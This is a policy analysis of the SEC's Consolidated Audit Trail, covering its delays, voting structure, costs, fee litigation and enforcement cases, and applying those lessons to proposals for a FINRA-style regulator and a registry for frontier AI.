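The exchanges and FINRA declared the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) complete on July 15, 2024, fourteen years after the SEC proposed it. The difficulty of building the system explains only part of the delay, because more than six and a half years passed before the exchanges and FINRA chose a contractor.

### Planned and actual dates

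| Step | Planned | Actual | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA submit a plan | Late April 2013 | September 30, 2014 | Governance |
| Exchanges and FINRA start reporting | November 15, 2017 | November 15, 2018, in part | Unfinished software, security worries, late choice of contractor |
| Large brokers start reporting | November 15, 2018 | June 22, 2020 (stocks), July 20, 2020 (options) | Change of contractor; the pandemic added two months |
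| Small brokers start reporting | November 15, 2019 | June 22, 2020, for those already reporting to the older OATS system; later for others | Same as for large brokers |
| Whole system complete | 2022, by a later estimate | July 15, 2024 | Customer database and other remaining functions |

The SEC took two years to turn its proposal into a rule. The rule gave the exchanges and FINRA about nine months to submit a plan. They asked for more time, and the SEC extended the deadline twice. Daly, writing for Global Trading, reports that they submitted the plan 519 days late. They had to agree on a design and on how to choose a contractor, which they covered in a separate plan. In February 2015 they replaced their first design plan, and they amended the new one twice over the following year.

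The SEC was also slow. According to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), it took fourteen months to publish the February 2015 plan for comment and almost seven more to approve it. These delays had little to do with technology, since nobody was building the audit trail yet.

In January 2017 the exchanges and FINRA chose a technology company, Thesys Technologies, to build the CAT. Their own first reports were due that November, so Thesys had ten months. The finished system would have to take in about 58 billion records a day, according to CAT NMS, the company the exchanges and FINRA had formed for the project. It would also have to link orders from markets that had always kept their records in different formats. The exchanges were also worried about hackers, and two months before the deadline the SEC had disclosed a break-in at its own filing system. The exchanges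 asked for another year. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chair, refused the day before the deadline, though he acknowledged that they could not meet it, according to Davis Polk's *The CAT is Peeking Out of the Bag*.

The deadline passed without any reports. In May 2018 the exchanges and FINRA sent the SEC a new schedule that moved their own reporting to November 2018 and large brokers' to November 2019, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Provides Update on CAT Implementation Delays*. By August they had missed some of the new dates. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018) quotes an SEC official who blamed both Thesys and its clients. The exchanges and FINRA began sending some data in November 2018 but acknowledged that the system still lacked required functions. In February 2019 they voted to replace Thesys with FINRA.

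The project moved much faster after that, and brokers began reporting stock orders to the CAT sixteen months after the vote. FINRA had run OATS for years. The exchanges and FINRA still made decisions by the same voting rules, so a more experienced contractor seems to have made a large difference by itself.

SEC Chair Clayton credited the progress to the choice of FINRA, phased reporting and financial penalties, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Highlights Successful Implementation of CAT*. Brokers joined in five phases, starting with basic stock and options orders. The penalties come from the SEC's *Amendments to the National Market System Plan Governing the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2020), which set target dates for four milestones. If the exchanges and FINRA missed a date, they could recover less of their costs from brokers. They also had to publish quarterly progress reports and send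 each one to their chief executives before voting on it.

The penalties probably did less than the other two changes to get brokers reporting. The SEC adopted them only five weeks before brokers started, although it had proposed them the previous September and the threat may have helped. The penalties also did not keep the rest of the project on time. Clayton had expected to finish by 2022, according to Bloomberg Law, but the last parts took two years longer.

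But the system was useful well before 2024. FINRA trusted its data enough to shut down OATS in September 2021. The customer database was among the last parts finished. The SEC had partly redesigned it in 2020 to protect privacy and has since decided to replace it with a much smaller one.

### Who votes on the audit trail

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT through a company called Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC. Each owner appoints one member of the company's operating committee, and each member has one vote. Major decisions, such as changes to the plan, important contracts and fees, need a two-thirds majority, which FINRA puts at 19 of the current 28 votes.

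Most of the exchanges belong to four corporate groups. Based on the SEC's April 2026 list of members, Cboe and Nasdaq have six votes each, the New York Stock Exchange's group has five, and Miami International's has four. Together the four groups have 21 votes, enough to pass anything. Blocking a major decision takes ten votes, which any two of the groups have between them, except New York and Miami, which have nine. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40 percent of US stock trading.

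A company that opens another exchange gets another vote in the CAT. The SEC tried to fix this problem in the committees that run public market data. In 2020 it ordered a new plan that gave each exchange group or independent exchange one vote, and a second vote if it had more than 15 percent of trading, according to Securities Regulation Daily's *SEC directs exchanges and FINRA to draft single* (2020). If the CAT gave one vote to each group and each independent member, there would be 11 votes, and blocking a major decision would take four voters. Two groups can block one now.

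Brokers send much of the data and pay part of the cost, but they have no vote on the operating committee. They have seats on a fourteen-member advisory committee, including separate seats for small, medium and large firms (Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC, 2026). Advisers can attend the operating committee's meetings, but the exchanges and FINRA can vote to meet without them and can withhold confidential information. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, complained to the SEC that the operating committee had completely ignored the advisers' recommendations. Giving brokers a vote would probably require a new law, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only SROs can vote on committees of this kind.

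The exchanges also had little reason to hurry. They had to pay to build the system before knowing how much they could recover from brokers, and the SEC would use it to supervise them as well as the brokers. The SEC could demand features without paying for them. FINRA had warned the SEC in 2010 that frequent technical changes would be "difficult and inefficient" under a joint plan.

FINRA has its own interests in this question, since it has lent the project money and one of its subsidiaries runs the database. Its main example of deadlock is also the long dispute over funding, not the construction of the system. The joint arrangement clearly slowed the planning before 2017, when the members had to negotiate everything. For the two years under Thesys, the effects of bad governance are harder to separate from those of an unrealistic deadline and a contractor that could not meet it.

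### The large trader register

The SEC set up its register of large traders much faster. Traders had to start registering in December 2011, about twenty months after the SEC proposed the rule. The SEC ran the register itself and used its existing filing system and the blue sheets, so it did not have to persuade a committee of exchanges or hire anyone to build a new database.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the task, since a register of several thousand forms is much simpler than a database that links billions of records a day. The SEC might also have been slow if it had built the CAT by itself. But it did not wait for the CAT, so it had a list of the biggest traders more than eight years before brokers began reporting orders to the CAT.

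### The SEC's November 2026 proposal

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to end the joint arrangement and run the CAT itself. It would rescind Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA to maintain the system, and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. The exchanges, FINRA and the brokers would then report directly to the SEC or to an organization it designated. According to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), the SEC would pay for the system with money from Congress instead of industry fees.

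According to Legis1, the reports and the limits on clock errors would stay largely the same, but firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

SEC chair Paul Atkins had announced the plan in an August letter to the operating committee. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027. He had also told staff to work out what resources the SEC would need to take over the system.

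Paying for the CAT through Congress has unusually broad support. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe, the exchange operator MEMX, Citadel and SIFMA, the main brokers' association, all backed the idea after the SEC asked for comments in April. SIFMA says in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that it first suggested SEC control almost a decade ago. The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition to the CAT's collection of personal data, also welcomed the November proposal. These groups have a financial interest, because they or their members would no longer pay for the CAT. But brokers and exchanges have fought over the project for years, so their agreement that the SEC should take more responsibility is still significant.

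Several questions remain open:

- **Who will operate the database?** SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could continue.
- **Who can use the data?** Nasdaq and Cboe want all the SROs to have equal access.
- **Who will repay the builders?** The exchanges and FINRA lent the project $915 million and have recovered only a fraction of the industry's share.
- **Who will speak for the brokers?** SIFMA wants a broader advisory committee, while FINRA suggests one that advises the contractor.
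- **What happens if Congress provides too little money?** The exchanges and FINRA would no longer have a duty to keep the system running.

The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule. SEC control would be an improvement because one agency would both decide what to collect and be responsible for the budget. But it would not make the SEC faster, and the SEC's work on the rule and the plan took almost four of the years before construction began.

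### Plans for a FINRA for AI

While the SEC is trying to take over a system that the securities industry runs, several prominent people want AI companies to help run their own regulator, modeled on FINRA. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and their fees pay for most of its work.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI spread. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, proposed one in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June and called it a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an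 independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan.

Thomas presents these plans as an alternative to improvised controls. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after release, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

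By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to create an AI regulator of this kind. Thomas thinks a law is essential to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. He suggests that until one passes, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the new body's standards.

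His own design is the most detailed. Any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and developers would elect the industry members jointly instead of getting one seat each. The body's staff would audit developers and test their models, including those used only internally. A charge on companies that sell computing would fund the body, partly so that it could hire engineers at around $1 million a year.

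The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, based on part of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models. It would approve the body's rules and control the threshold for membership. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a set date and write the rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one. This power is a sensible answer to the problem the SEC had in 2017, when it could refuse to extend a deadline but had no good way to get the work done.

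The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a commentary that this arrangement would not stay private for long. In the 1930s the SEC's chair, William O. Douglas, expected the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After self-regulation fell short, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Cato also raises a constitutional problem. A private body that can keep a company's model off the market needs close government supervision, but that supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

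Cato would prefer several specialized private evaluators, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. For example, an evaluator of cyber risks could report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and an evaluator of biological risks to the health department. The government would either issue any order that blocks a model or punishes a company, or review the order before it took effect.

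Dividing a registry among specialized bodies would be a bad way to organize it, even though specialization has advantages for testing. If a developer sent different records about one model to three bodies, someone would later have to combine them, as SEC staff had to do with the exchanges' separate audit trails after the Flash Crash. Cato would leave capability thresholds to CAISI because they need to be uniform, and the need for uniformity is also a good reason to give CAISI the registry.

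### Expertise or deadlock

The CAT is not a direct test of these plans, because the group that owns it is very different from FINRA. FINRA has its own staff and a board with 12 public members and 10 from the industry, while the CAT's operating committee consists only of the exchanges and FINRA. Giving each AI developer a vote would recreate some of the committee's problems, which a regulator modeled on FINRA would avoid.

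If four developers each had one vote and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, any two of them could block a rule. Even a 22-member board like FINRA's could deadlock under that requirement, because its ten industry members could block a decision by voting together. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat at first, but that is when the board would write its most important rules. Ownership ties among AI companies could also create voting blocs.

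Industry expertise helped the CAT, but mostly through FINRA's staff, who knew how to run an audit trail. The brokers knew which reporting rules would cause trouble but had no vote. An AI registry should therefore let developers and cloud companies comment on the forms early and test them, but not let them decide what the government may ask.

FINRA's experience also suggests a reason not to put an industry body in charge of the registry. FINRA told the SEC that neither it nor any exchange has the authority to require reports from every firm that now reports to the CAT. An AI body would have the same problem if its members were developers, because a registry also needs reports from cloud companies, chip sellers and some deployers. Developers would also be reluctant to send their secrets to an organization partly run by competitors. Thomas himself would have the supervisor, rather than the industry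 body, keep a list of approved models with downloadable weights.

A government agency would be the better choice to run the registry. An industry body, if Congress creates one, would write and run the technical tests. The main objection is political. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, while the industry body's board would be harder to control. But a registry created by Congress would be harder to abolish than the reporting program that President Trump ended in 2025, although a hostile administration could still neglect it.

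### How fast a registry could start

A registry built on the CAT's schedule would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI. The exchanges and FINRA were seventeen months late with their plan alone, more than three times the gap between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If Congress required a single system to link every developer, training run, model and product before anyone could use it, the design would probably be out of date before the contractor finished.

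Much of an AI registry doesn't need such a system. The Commerce Department sent its survey to developers less than three months after President Biden signed his order on AI. With so few companies to cover, officials could start with a short form and a secure way to send it. They could add cloud companies' reports next and automatic links between records later. The CAT also began with basic orders and added more later, but an AI registry could start collecting information without waiting years.

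A fast start also depends on who can change the requirements. The CAT's designers put many technical details into a plan whose amendments needed the SEC's approval, and small changes could take months or years. A law for an AI registry should set who must report, what the government may do with the data and the penalty for missing a deadline. The agency should be able to change the forms and the compute threshold on its own after a short comment period, because questions written for this year's models may not suit next year's.

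## What the audit trail cost and who paid

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more to run than the SEC predicted, and brokers are still in court over the bill. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, according to the SEC's concept release, and about $156 million for 2026.

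### Why the estimate was wrong

The exchanges and FINRA planned for the CAT to take in 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events.

| | Cost per year | Volume per year | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion records | $3.82 |
| First 2025 budget, with 2024 volume | $248 million | 154 trillion events | $1.61 |
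| Actual 2024 cost in 2016 dollars, with a lower count of volume | $173 million | 97 trillion messages | $1.79 |

Each record cost less than half as much as expected, but there were more than ten times as many records, so the total cost was more than four times the estimate. The second row is approximate because the budget and the volume come from different years, and an "event" may not be the same as a "record" in the original plan. The third row avoids the mismatch in years and shows how much the result depends on the counting method. It uses the SEC's March 2026 funding order, which gives an average of 384 billion messages a day for 2024, or about 97 trillion a year. Even with that lower count, the cost per million was less than half the estimate.

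Most of the growth came from options. A stock with ten expiry dates and forty strike prices (the prices at which the holder can buy or sell the shares) has 800 options, counting both puts and calls. When the share price moves, a market maker may have to update its quotes for all of them. The median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many. Options market makers' quotes made up about two thirds of the CAT's messages in 2024 by the funding order's count, and a larger share by other counts.

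Cloud services, which store and process the data, have made up 66 to 75 percent of the CAT's running costs since 2021, while legal, insurance and other administrative costs have made up only 5 to 7 percent. The SEC had no data to separate the cost of regulators' searches from the rest of the cloud bill, so it isn't clear how much regulators could save by searching less.

The SEC's claim that costs have grown more slowly than the market is true when the market is measured by messages. For trading, it is true only if 2025 is included, when costs fell and trading jumped. Between 2021 and 2024, running costs rose 33 percent after inflation, while the number of shares traded rose 20 percent and the number of options contracts 27 percent.

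### The cost of building it

In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost $37.5 million to $65 million to build. Its funding order puts the actual cost at $58.6 million in 2016 dollars. But Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the CAT had taken over $500 million to build, nearly eight times the SEC's highest estimate.

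The court's figure and the SEC's build cost measure different things. The court used the $518 million spent by the end of 2022, which seems to include running costs. The SEC's yearly figures add up to $463 million in 2016 dollars by then, or roughly $520 million in the prices of each year. The SEC's build cost counts spending only from April 2019, so it leaves out the first contractor, Thesys. The exchanges and FINRA spent about $73 million in 2016 dollars on Thesys's system before writing it off. Adding that gives what is probably the fairest build cost, about $131 million, which is twice the top of the SEC's range.

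The SEC also compares five years of total costs with its estimate and finds them only 5 percent above the highest estimate of $539 million. But it counts from 2019, and brokers didn't start reporting until June 2020. Costs from 2020 to 2024 were $710 million in 2016 dollars, almost a third more than the highest estimate.

None of these figures includes what brokers spend on their own reporting. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost the whole industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year, most of it at broker-dealers. Some of that replaced spending on older systems. By that estimate, the central database would have been about 3 percent of the yearly cost. The SEC has not checked the estimate since. When Citadel Securities and SIFMA asked for a new survey, the SEC replied in the funding order that the fee model did not affect reporting costs.

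The CAT hasn't spared brokers much work on blue sheets either. The SEC made 5,109 blue sheet requests in 2024, up from 3,722 ten years earlier. It expects to make even more now that the CAT no longer holds customers' names.

### Cutting the bill

Costs peaked in 2024 at $173 million in 2016 dollars. They fell to $147 million in 2025, and the SEC expects $117 million to $118 million in 2026, about twice its original estimate after inflation. The SEC projects that costs would have reached $204 million without the savings measures, but it assumes they would have kept rising by 8.5 percent a year.

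The first large saving came from the December 2024 decision to stop linking options market makers' quotes. The exchanges and FINRA expected the changes approved that month to save $16 million a year in 2016 dollars, and costs fell by $26 million the next year. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the SEC relaxed more requirements in September 2025, two months after the appeals court's ruling. The SEC approved another set of cuts on March 27, 2026. The 2025 and 2026 measures shortened how long the CAT keeps data, reduced the reprocessing of late records, withdrew some search tools and capped spending.

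Keeping data for less time does little harm to daily surveillance, which mostly uses recent trades, but it matters more in slow investigations. The SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, but up to ten to recover the profits of a deliberate fraud, so it may need records that the CAT has already deleted.

Reprocessing is expensive because the operator has to rerun the linking software whenever firms send late corrections. If the operator reprocesses less often, a corrected record may reach the database without being linked to the rest of the order, and an investigator has to link it by hand. Removing search tools also shifts work to the database's users. A regulator with many programmers can write its own searches, but lawyers and examiners who relied on a simple search screen have to ask a colleague.

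The spending cap may be the riskiest measure, because neither the SEC nor the CAT's operator controls how many quotes market makers send. If volume jumps, the operator may have to delay processing or drop a function. This may be most likely during a market crash, when regulators need the data most.

### The dispute over fees

According to the CAT NMS Plan's website, the exchanges and FINRA paid the full cost of the CAT from 2012 until the first fee model took effect. They lent money to the company that owns the CAT, on the understanding that brokers would eventually cover part of the cost. The 2016 plan included a fee model that never took effect. It would have charged brokers by the number of messages they sent and exchanges by their share of trading, with firms of similar size paying the same flat fee. Brokers would not have known their cost per message until the end of the month, and they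 would also have paid for orders that were never filled and so earned them nothing.

In September 2023 the SEC approved a simpler funding model, the fifth that the exchanges and FINRA had submitted. It charges a fee for each share traded and counts an options contract as 100 shares. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange each pay a third. For trades made off an exchange, FINRA pays the exchange's third. At the highest rates charged up to 2025, including a fee for past costs, each broker would have paid 1.6 cents on a trade of 1,000 shares. Making the same trade with a market maker usually costs about $6.60.

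Fees based on shares traded are easy to calculate, but the number of records is what makes the CAT expensive. In 2024, 469 firms that traded for themselves or made markets entered 99.5 percent of stock orders but accounted for less than 45 percent of the shares traded. A firm that sends a million quotes and trades on none of them adds a million records and pays nothing. The earlier model would at least have given firms a reason to send fewer messages.

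The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities challenged the 2023 model in court. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down for two reasons.

The first was that the SEC had always said exchanges and brokers would share the cost, but the new model let the exchanges and FINRA recover their third from brokers through other fees. If only FINRA did so, brokers would pay 77 percent of the total, and if all the exchanges did too, brokers would pay all of it. The SEC had not explained this change or considered how it would affect spending. The exchanges vote on the CAT's budget and would have little reason to keep it down if brokers paid for everything.

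The SEC argued that it could stop unfair fees when the exchanges filed them. Brasher answered that such fees take effect as soon as an exchange files them, unless the SEC suspends them, and that nobody can go to court if the SEC does not suspend one.

The court's second reason was that the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though running costs were nearly four times its highest estimate. The court did not object to splitting fees into thirds, and it left open whether the CAT itself is lawful.

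The court expected little disruption because the CAT had operated for years without a fee model, but it had relied on loans from its owners during that time. Before the ruling took effect on December 1, 2025, the owners stopped sending invoices. Their company warned the SEC that nobody could assume the owners would lend more and that the company might not be able to continue.

### The 2026 fee model

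The SEC approved a replacement model on March 16, 2026. It keeps the split into thirds but bars the exchanges and FINRA from creating new fees that pass their share directly to brokers. NYSE Arca (2026) planned the first invoices for June, covering trades made in May. The model expires on March 31, 2028, because the SEC did not want a permanent arrangement while it was reconsidering the whole system.

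The ban on passing on costs is only partial. An exchange may not add a "CAT fee", but it can ask to raise an existing fee, and the SEC would have to find the higher fee reasonable. FINRA has promised not to introduce a cost recovery fee while the current model is in effect. If it instead recovered its share through higher membership fees, brokers would bear about 79 percent of the total, slightly more than under the model the court rejected. The SEC has now analyzed that possibility, which was much of what the court had asked for.

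Brokers also owe two thirds of the recoverable past costs. The exchanges and FINRA cover the other third by canceling some of the loans they made. They alone bear about $79 million (in 2016 dollars) that they agreed not to recover, much of it from the years of the failed first contract.

The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers will pay a total of $104.6 million for 2026. Market makers may pay $26 million to $79 million of that, depending on how often they also trade for customers. Firms will probably pass most of it on. About 38.6 million customers traded stocks or options in the last quarter of 2025, so the CAT costs roughly $4 a year per customer on average, though active traders pay far more.

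The same two opponents returned to the Eleventh Circuit within days, according to the American Securities Association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them. The court denied a stay in July in *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), so the exchanges and FINRA can collect the fees in the meantime. It does not appear to have ruled on the funding model by early December.

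Citadel also wants back the money it paid under the first funding model. Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC* (2026) puts the disputed sum at $119 million. In February the SEC refused to act immediately to stop the CAT's operators from spending it.

### Paying through Congress

The SEC's November 2026 proposal would end these fees and pay for the CAT with money from Congress, as SIFMA and others had asked. If the SEC had to justify $156 million in its budget every year, it would have more reason to ask whether it needs every options quote. Without the fees, brokers and exchanges would also have no reason to litigate over how to divide them.

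Taxpayers might not end up paying, however. The SEC already charges a small Section 31 fee on sales of securities, and by law it sets the rate to raise as much as Congress appropriates to it. Unless Congress changed that law, appropriating money for the CAT would raise the fee, and investors would still pay when they sold shares. The SEC had asked in its concept release about using Section 31 fees, which would be a sensible choice because exchanges already know how to collect them.

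The main risk is that Congress would have to approve the money each year. The SEC's budget is a little over $2 billion, so the CAT would add about 7 percent. A Congress that wanted a smaller SEC could refuse the increase, leaving the agency to choose between paying for the database and paying its investigators. A government shutdown like the 43-day one in late 2025 would also be a problem, since the CAT receives data every trading day and the cloud company expects payment.

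The advocacy group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control of the audit trail, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). This is good advice because the transition, if it lasts until late 2027 as Atkins expects, will end only a few months before the current fees expire. If Congress has not provided money by April 2028, the exchanges and FINRA might have to lend again. If the court strikes down the fees before then, the shortfall would come sooner.

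### What an AI registry would cost

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal remains the best official guide to the paperwork for a registry of frontier AI. The table extends the proposal's estimate to two larger registries. The filer counts in the second and third rows, the four hours for a short form and the $150 hourly rate are assumptions.

| Registry | Filers | Hours each per year | Total hours | Cost to filers |
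|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | 15 | 333 | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| 50 developers and 50 compute providers | 100 | 333 | 33,300 | $5 million |
| Deployers, with a short form | 100,000 | 4 | 400,000 | $60 million |

Each company in the first row would spend about $50,000 a year, less than 0.05% of the $140 million it might pay to rent chips for a single run of 10^26 operations. If 100,000 deployers each spent half a working day on a form, the total cost would be more than twice what the SEC estimated in 2021 for all large traders.

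The government's own costs would also be modest. If an agency employed twenty people at $250,000 each, including overhead, and spent another $5 million on secure computers and inspections, it would cost $10 million a year, about a fifteenth of the CAT's 2026 budget. The data would take up almost no space. If 50 developers each updated entries for 20 models every quarter, the registry would receive 4,000 entries a year, fewer than the CAT receives in a millisecond of a busy day.

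Logging how people use the models would be much more expensive. Suppose a billion people each send ten requests a day. One short record per request would produce about 3.7 trillion records a year and cost only about $6 million at the CAT's rate of roughly $1.60 per million. But an AI agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, such as searching the web, running a program or calling another agent. If each request took 50 steps and the registry recorded them all, it would receive about 180 trillion records a year, more than the CAT did in 2024, at a cost of nearly $300 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because one step by an agent can contain pages of text, far more than the short line of codes in a stock order.

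The volume would also be as hard to predict as the volume of options quotes was. A developer could release a cheaper model that takes ten times as many steps, and the registry's bill would rise even if the rules stayed the same. If officials need to know how widely people use a model, developers could report monthly totals, which would come to 12,000 numbers a year for a thousand models.

### Who should pay for an AI registry

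Charging developers is the obvious choice because they create the need for the registry and can afford it. Fifteen developers would pay about $670,000 each for a $10 million registry. A flat fee would be better than one based on training compute, which would give developers a reason to underreport their compute. Securities regulators avoid this problem because exchanges already record how many shares each broker trades, while an AI registry often has to rely on the developer's own figures. A flat fee would be harder on small developers, so the law could exempt those with little revenue. Depending on so few payers would also be unwise, because losing two or three would leave the budget short, and the rest would expect a say in how the agency spent their money.

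Compute providers could pay by the chip-hour. If they rented out five million chips all year, a $10 million registry would cost them about two hundredths of a cent per chip-hour, against a rental price of around $2. Cloud companies already measure chip-hours to bill their customers, and many more customers would share the cost. But most of those customers don't train frontier models, and Google could avoid the fee by training on its own chips unless the law also charged companies for the chips they use themselves. A chip-hour fee makes more sense for funding a much larger organization, such as the AI regulator that Mark Thomas proposed.

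Public money seems the best way to fund the registry itself. The amount is too small to justify years of argument over a fee formula, and the public benefits from knowing who trains powerful models. An agency funded by Congress also doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. The weakness, as with the CAT, is that a government that disliked the registry could withhold its funding without repealing the law.

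Congress could reduce that danger by funding the agency for several years at a time and letting it charge developers a flat fee if the money ran out. Congress would need to write the fee and its cap into the law, because a fee that the agency created later would be open to the kind of lawsuit the SEC lost. The agency should also publish its actual costs every year and be required to reconsider what it collects if they exceed the estimate by, say, half. The SEC's costs had passed that point long before the Eleventh Circuit faulted it for relying on its 2016 analysis.

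## What regulators did with the data

Regulators use trading records to find misconduct that nobody has reported, prove cases against people they already suspect, reconstruct unusual days in the market, and write rules. The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to help with all four. There is little public evidence of how much it has helped, and the best-documented success at finding unreported misconduct came from the older blue sheets.

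### Finding misconduct that nobody reported

The SEC's insider trading investigations have usually begun with a referral from FINRA or a tip from an informant. In 2010 the SEC's Market Abuse Unit set up the Analysis and Detection Center to look for suspects in the trading data itself, especially people who repeatedly bought shares shortly before a merger.

The group had no direct feed of trades. It searched the blue sheet responses that brokers had sent for earlier investigations, about 10 billion rows going back 15 years, according to Fortune's *Here's How the SEC Is Using Big Data to Catch Insider Trading* (2016). An in-house program called Artemis looked for patterns in these records and for relationships among traders.

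One of the people the group found was Gary Pusey, a plumber who had traded ahead of at least 10 deals in 2014 and 2015. Barclays, where his friend Steven McClatchey was a director, had advised a company in every deal. Pusey made about $76,000, or at most $7,600 a deal on average, so no single trade would have attracted much attention. The data provided the lead but did not show where he got his information. Pusey told investigators that after he began cooperating in December 2015. Both men pleaded guilty in 2016.

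Repeated purchases before mergers are revealing because luck is unlikely to explain them. Suppose a bank advises on 50 mergers, and an innocent investor has a 2 percent chance of buying the target's shares shortly before any one of them. The chance of buying before at least one merger is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, so about 6.4 million out of 10 million investors would do so by luck. The chance of buying before 10 or more of the mergers is about 1 in 20 million, so a search for such investors would find an average of 0.5 innocent people among the 10 million. Real investors would produce more false alarms, because some specialize in one industry or in guessing which companies will merge, but the list would still be short enough for staff to check.

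By late 2016 this kind of search had produced nine insider trading cases, about 7 percent of those the SEC had brought since 2014. *Increased Use of Big Data in SEC Enforcement* (Gray and Fata, 2017) credits data analysis with a drastic increase in SEC enforcement actions of all kinds, from 574 in 2006 to 868 in 2016. Nine cases cannot explain much of that increase. Some of the SEC's other new tools searched company accounts instead of trades, and Congress had given the agency new powers and a whistleblower program in 2010.

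The blue sheet collection was also limited to trades that somebody had already asked about. The CAT covers every trade in US stocks and listed options, so it should be much better for this kind of search. But Better Markets (2026) objects in a letter to the SEC that the CAT now deletes data older than three years. Pusey made his trades within two years, so a search could still find someone like him. An insider who traded before only two mergers a year would have about six suspicious trades in the database at any time.

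FINRA runs much of the routine surveillance with CAT data. FINRA (2026) told the SEC that it looks for insider trading, front-running and several kinds of manipulation, and checks whether brokers get their customers good prices. It also uses the data to decide what to examine at each firm, so it has to request fewer records. In some cases, a shared CAT Customer ID (CCID) was the only apparent connection between accounts involved in problematic trading at different firms. In others, it showed that suspicious-looking trading had an innocent explanation, so FINRA could drop the matter without contacting the brokers.

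These benefits are plausible, but FINRA gives no figures for searches, surveillance patterns, referrals to the SEC or dropped inquiries, and it names none of the cases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell even roughly how many cases the CCID has affected.

### Proving a case

On December 14, 2022, the SEC announced the largest case in which it has credited the CAT. It charged Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a major asset manager, and Alan Williams, a former financial professional, with a front-running scheme that made at least $47 million. According to the SEC, Billimek told Williams about his employer's large orders before the market knew of them, and Williams traded the same shares first, then closed his position after the orders had moved the price. For example, if Williams had bought 100,000 shares at $50 and the orders had pushed the price to $50.40, he would have made $40,000 in a few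 hours. Billimek later pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence.

The SEC said its staff had used the CAT to "uncover" Williams's trading and work out how he profited. That wording leaves open whether staff found Williams by searching the database or already suspected him. Either way, they had to compare his trades with the employer's orders within each day, and the CAT contains both, with the time of each event.

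Better Markets cites two later cases in which the SEC credited the database. The table compares all three with the Pusey case and covers whether blue sheets would have been enough.

| Case | Charges announced | Alleged profit | Would blue sheets have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusey and McClatchey, insider trading | May 2016 | About $76,000 | Yes, the SEC used them |
| Billimek and Williams, front-running | December 2022 | At least $47 million | Perhaps, with much more work |
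| Zachary Stevenson, spoofing | December 2024 | Over $380,000 | No |
| Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, insider trading | August 2025 | Over $2 million | Probably |

Stevenson's case is the best evidence that the CAT can expose manipulation that blue sheets would miss. According to the SEC, he took a position in a thinly traded stock and minutes later placed orders he never meant to have filled. After those orders moved the price in his favor, he sold at a profit and canceled them. Blue sheets would have left out the canceled orders and made him look like a skillful day trader. He also used accounts at different brokers, including accounts in other people's names. Under the older systems, staff could have collected his canceled orders from several audit trails and matched them to his name by hand, but they would have needed a strong reason to try.

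Blue sheets could have shown that Chen and Zhen traded before news about their employer's clients on at least 13 occasions, since investigators mainly needed to know who had bought and on what day. The Billimek case is harder to judge because blue sheets have usually shown the time of a trade only for large traders, though Williams may have traded enough to count as one. Investigators would still have had to get the employer's orders separately.

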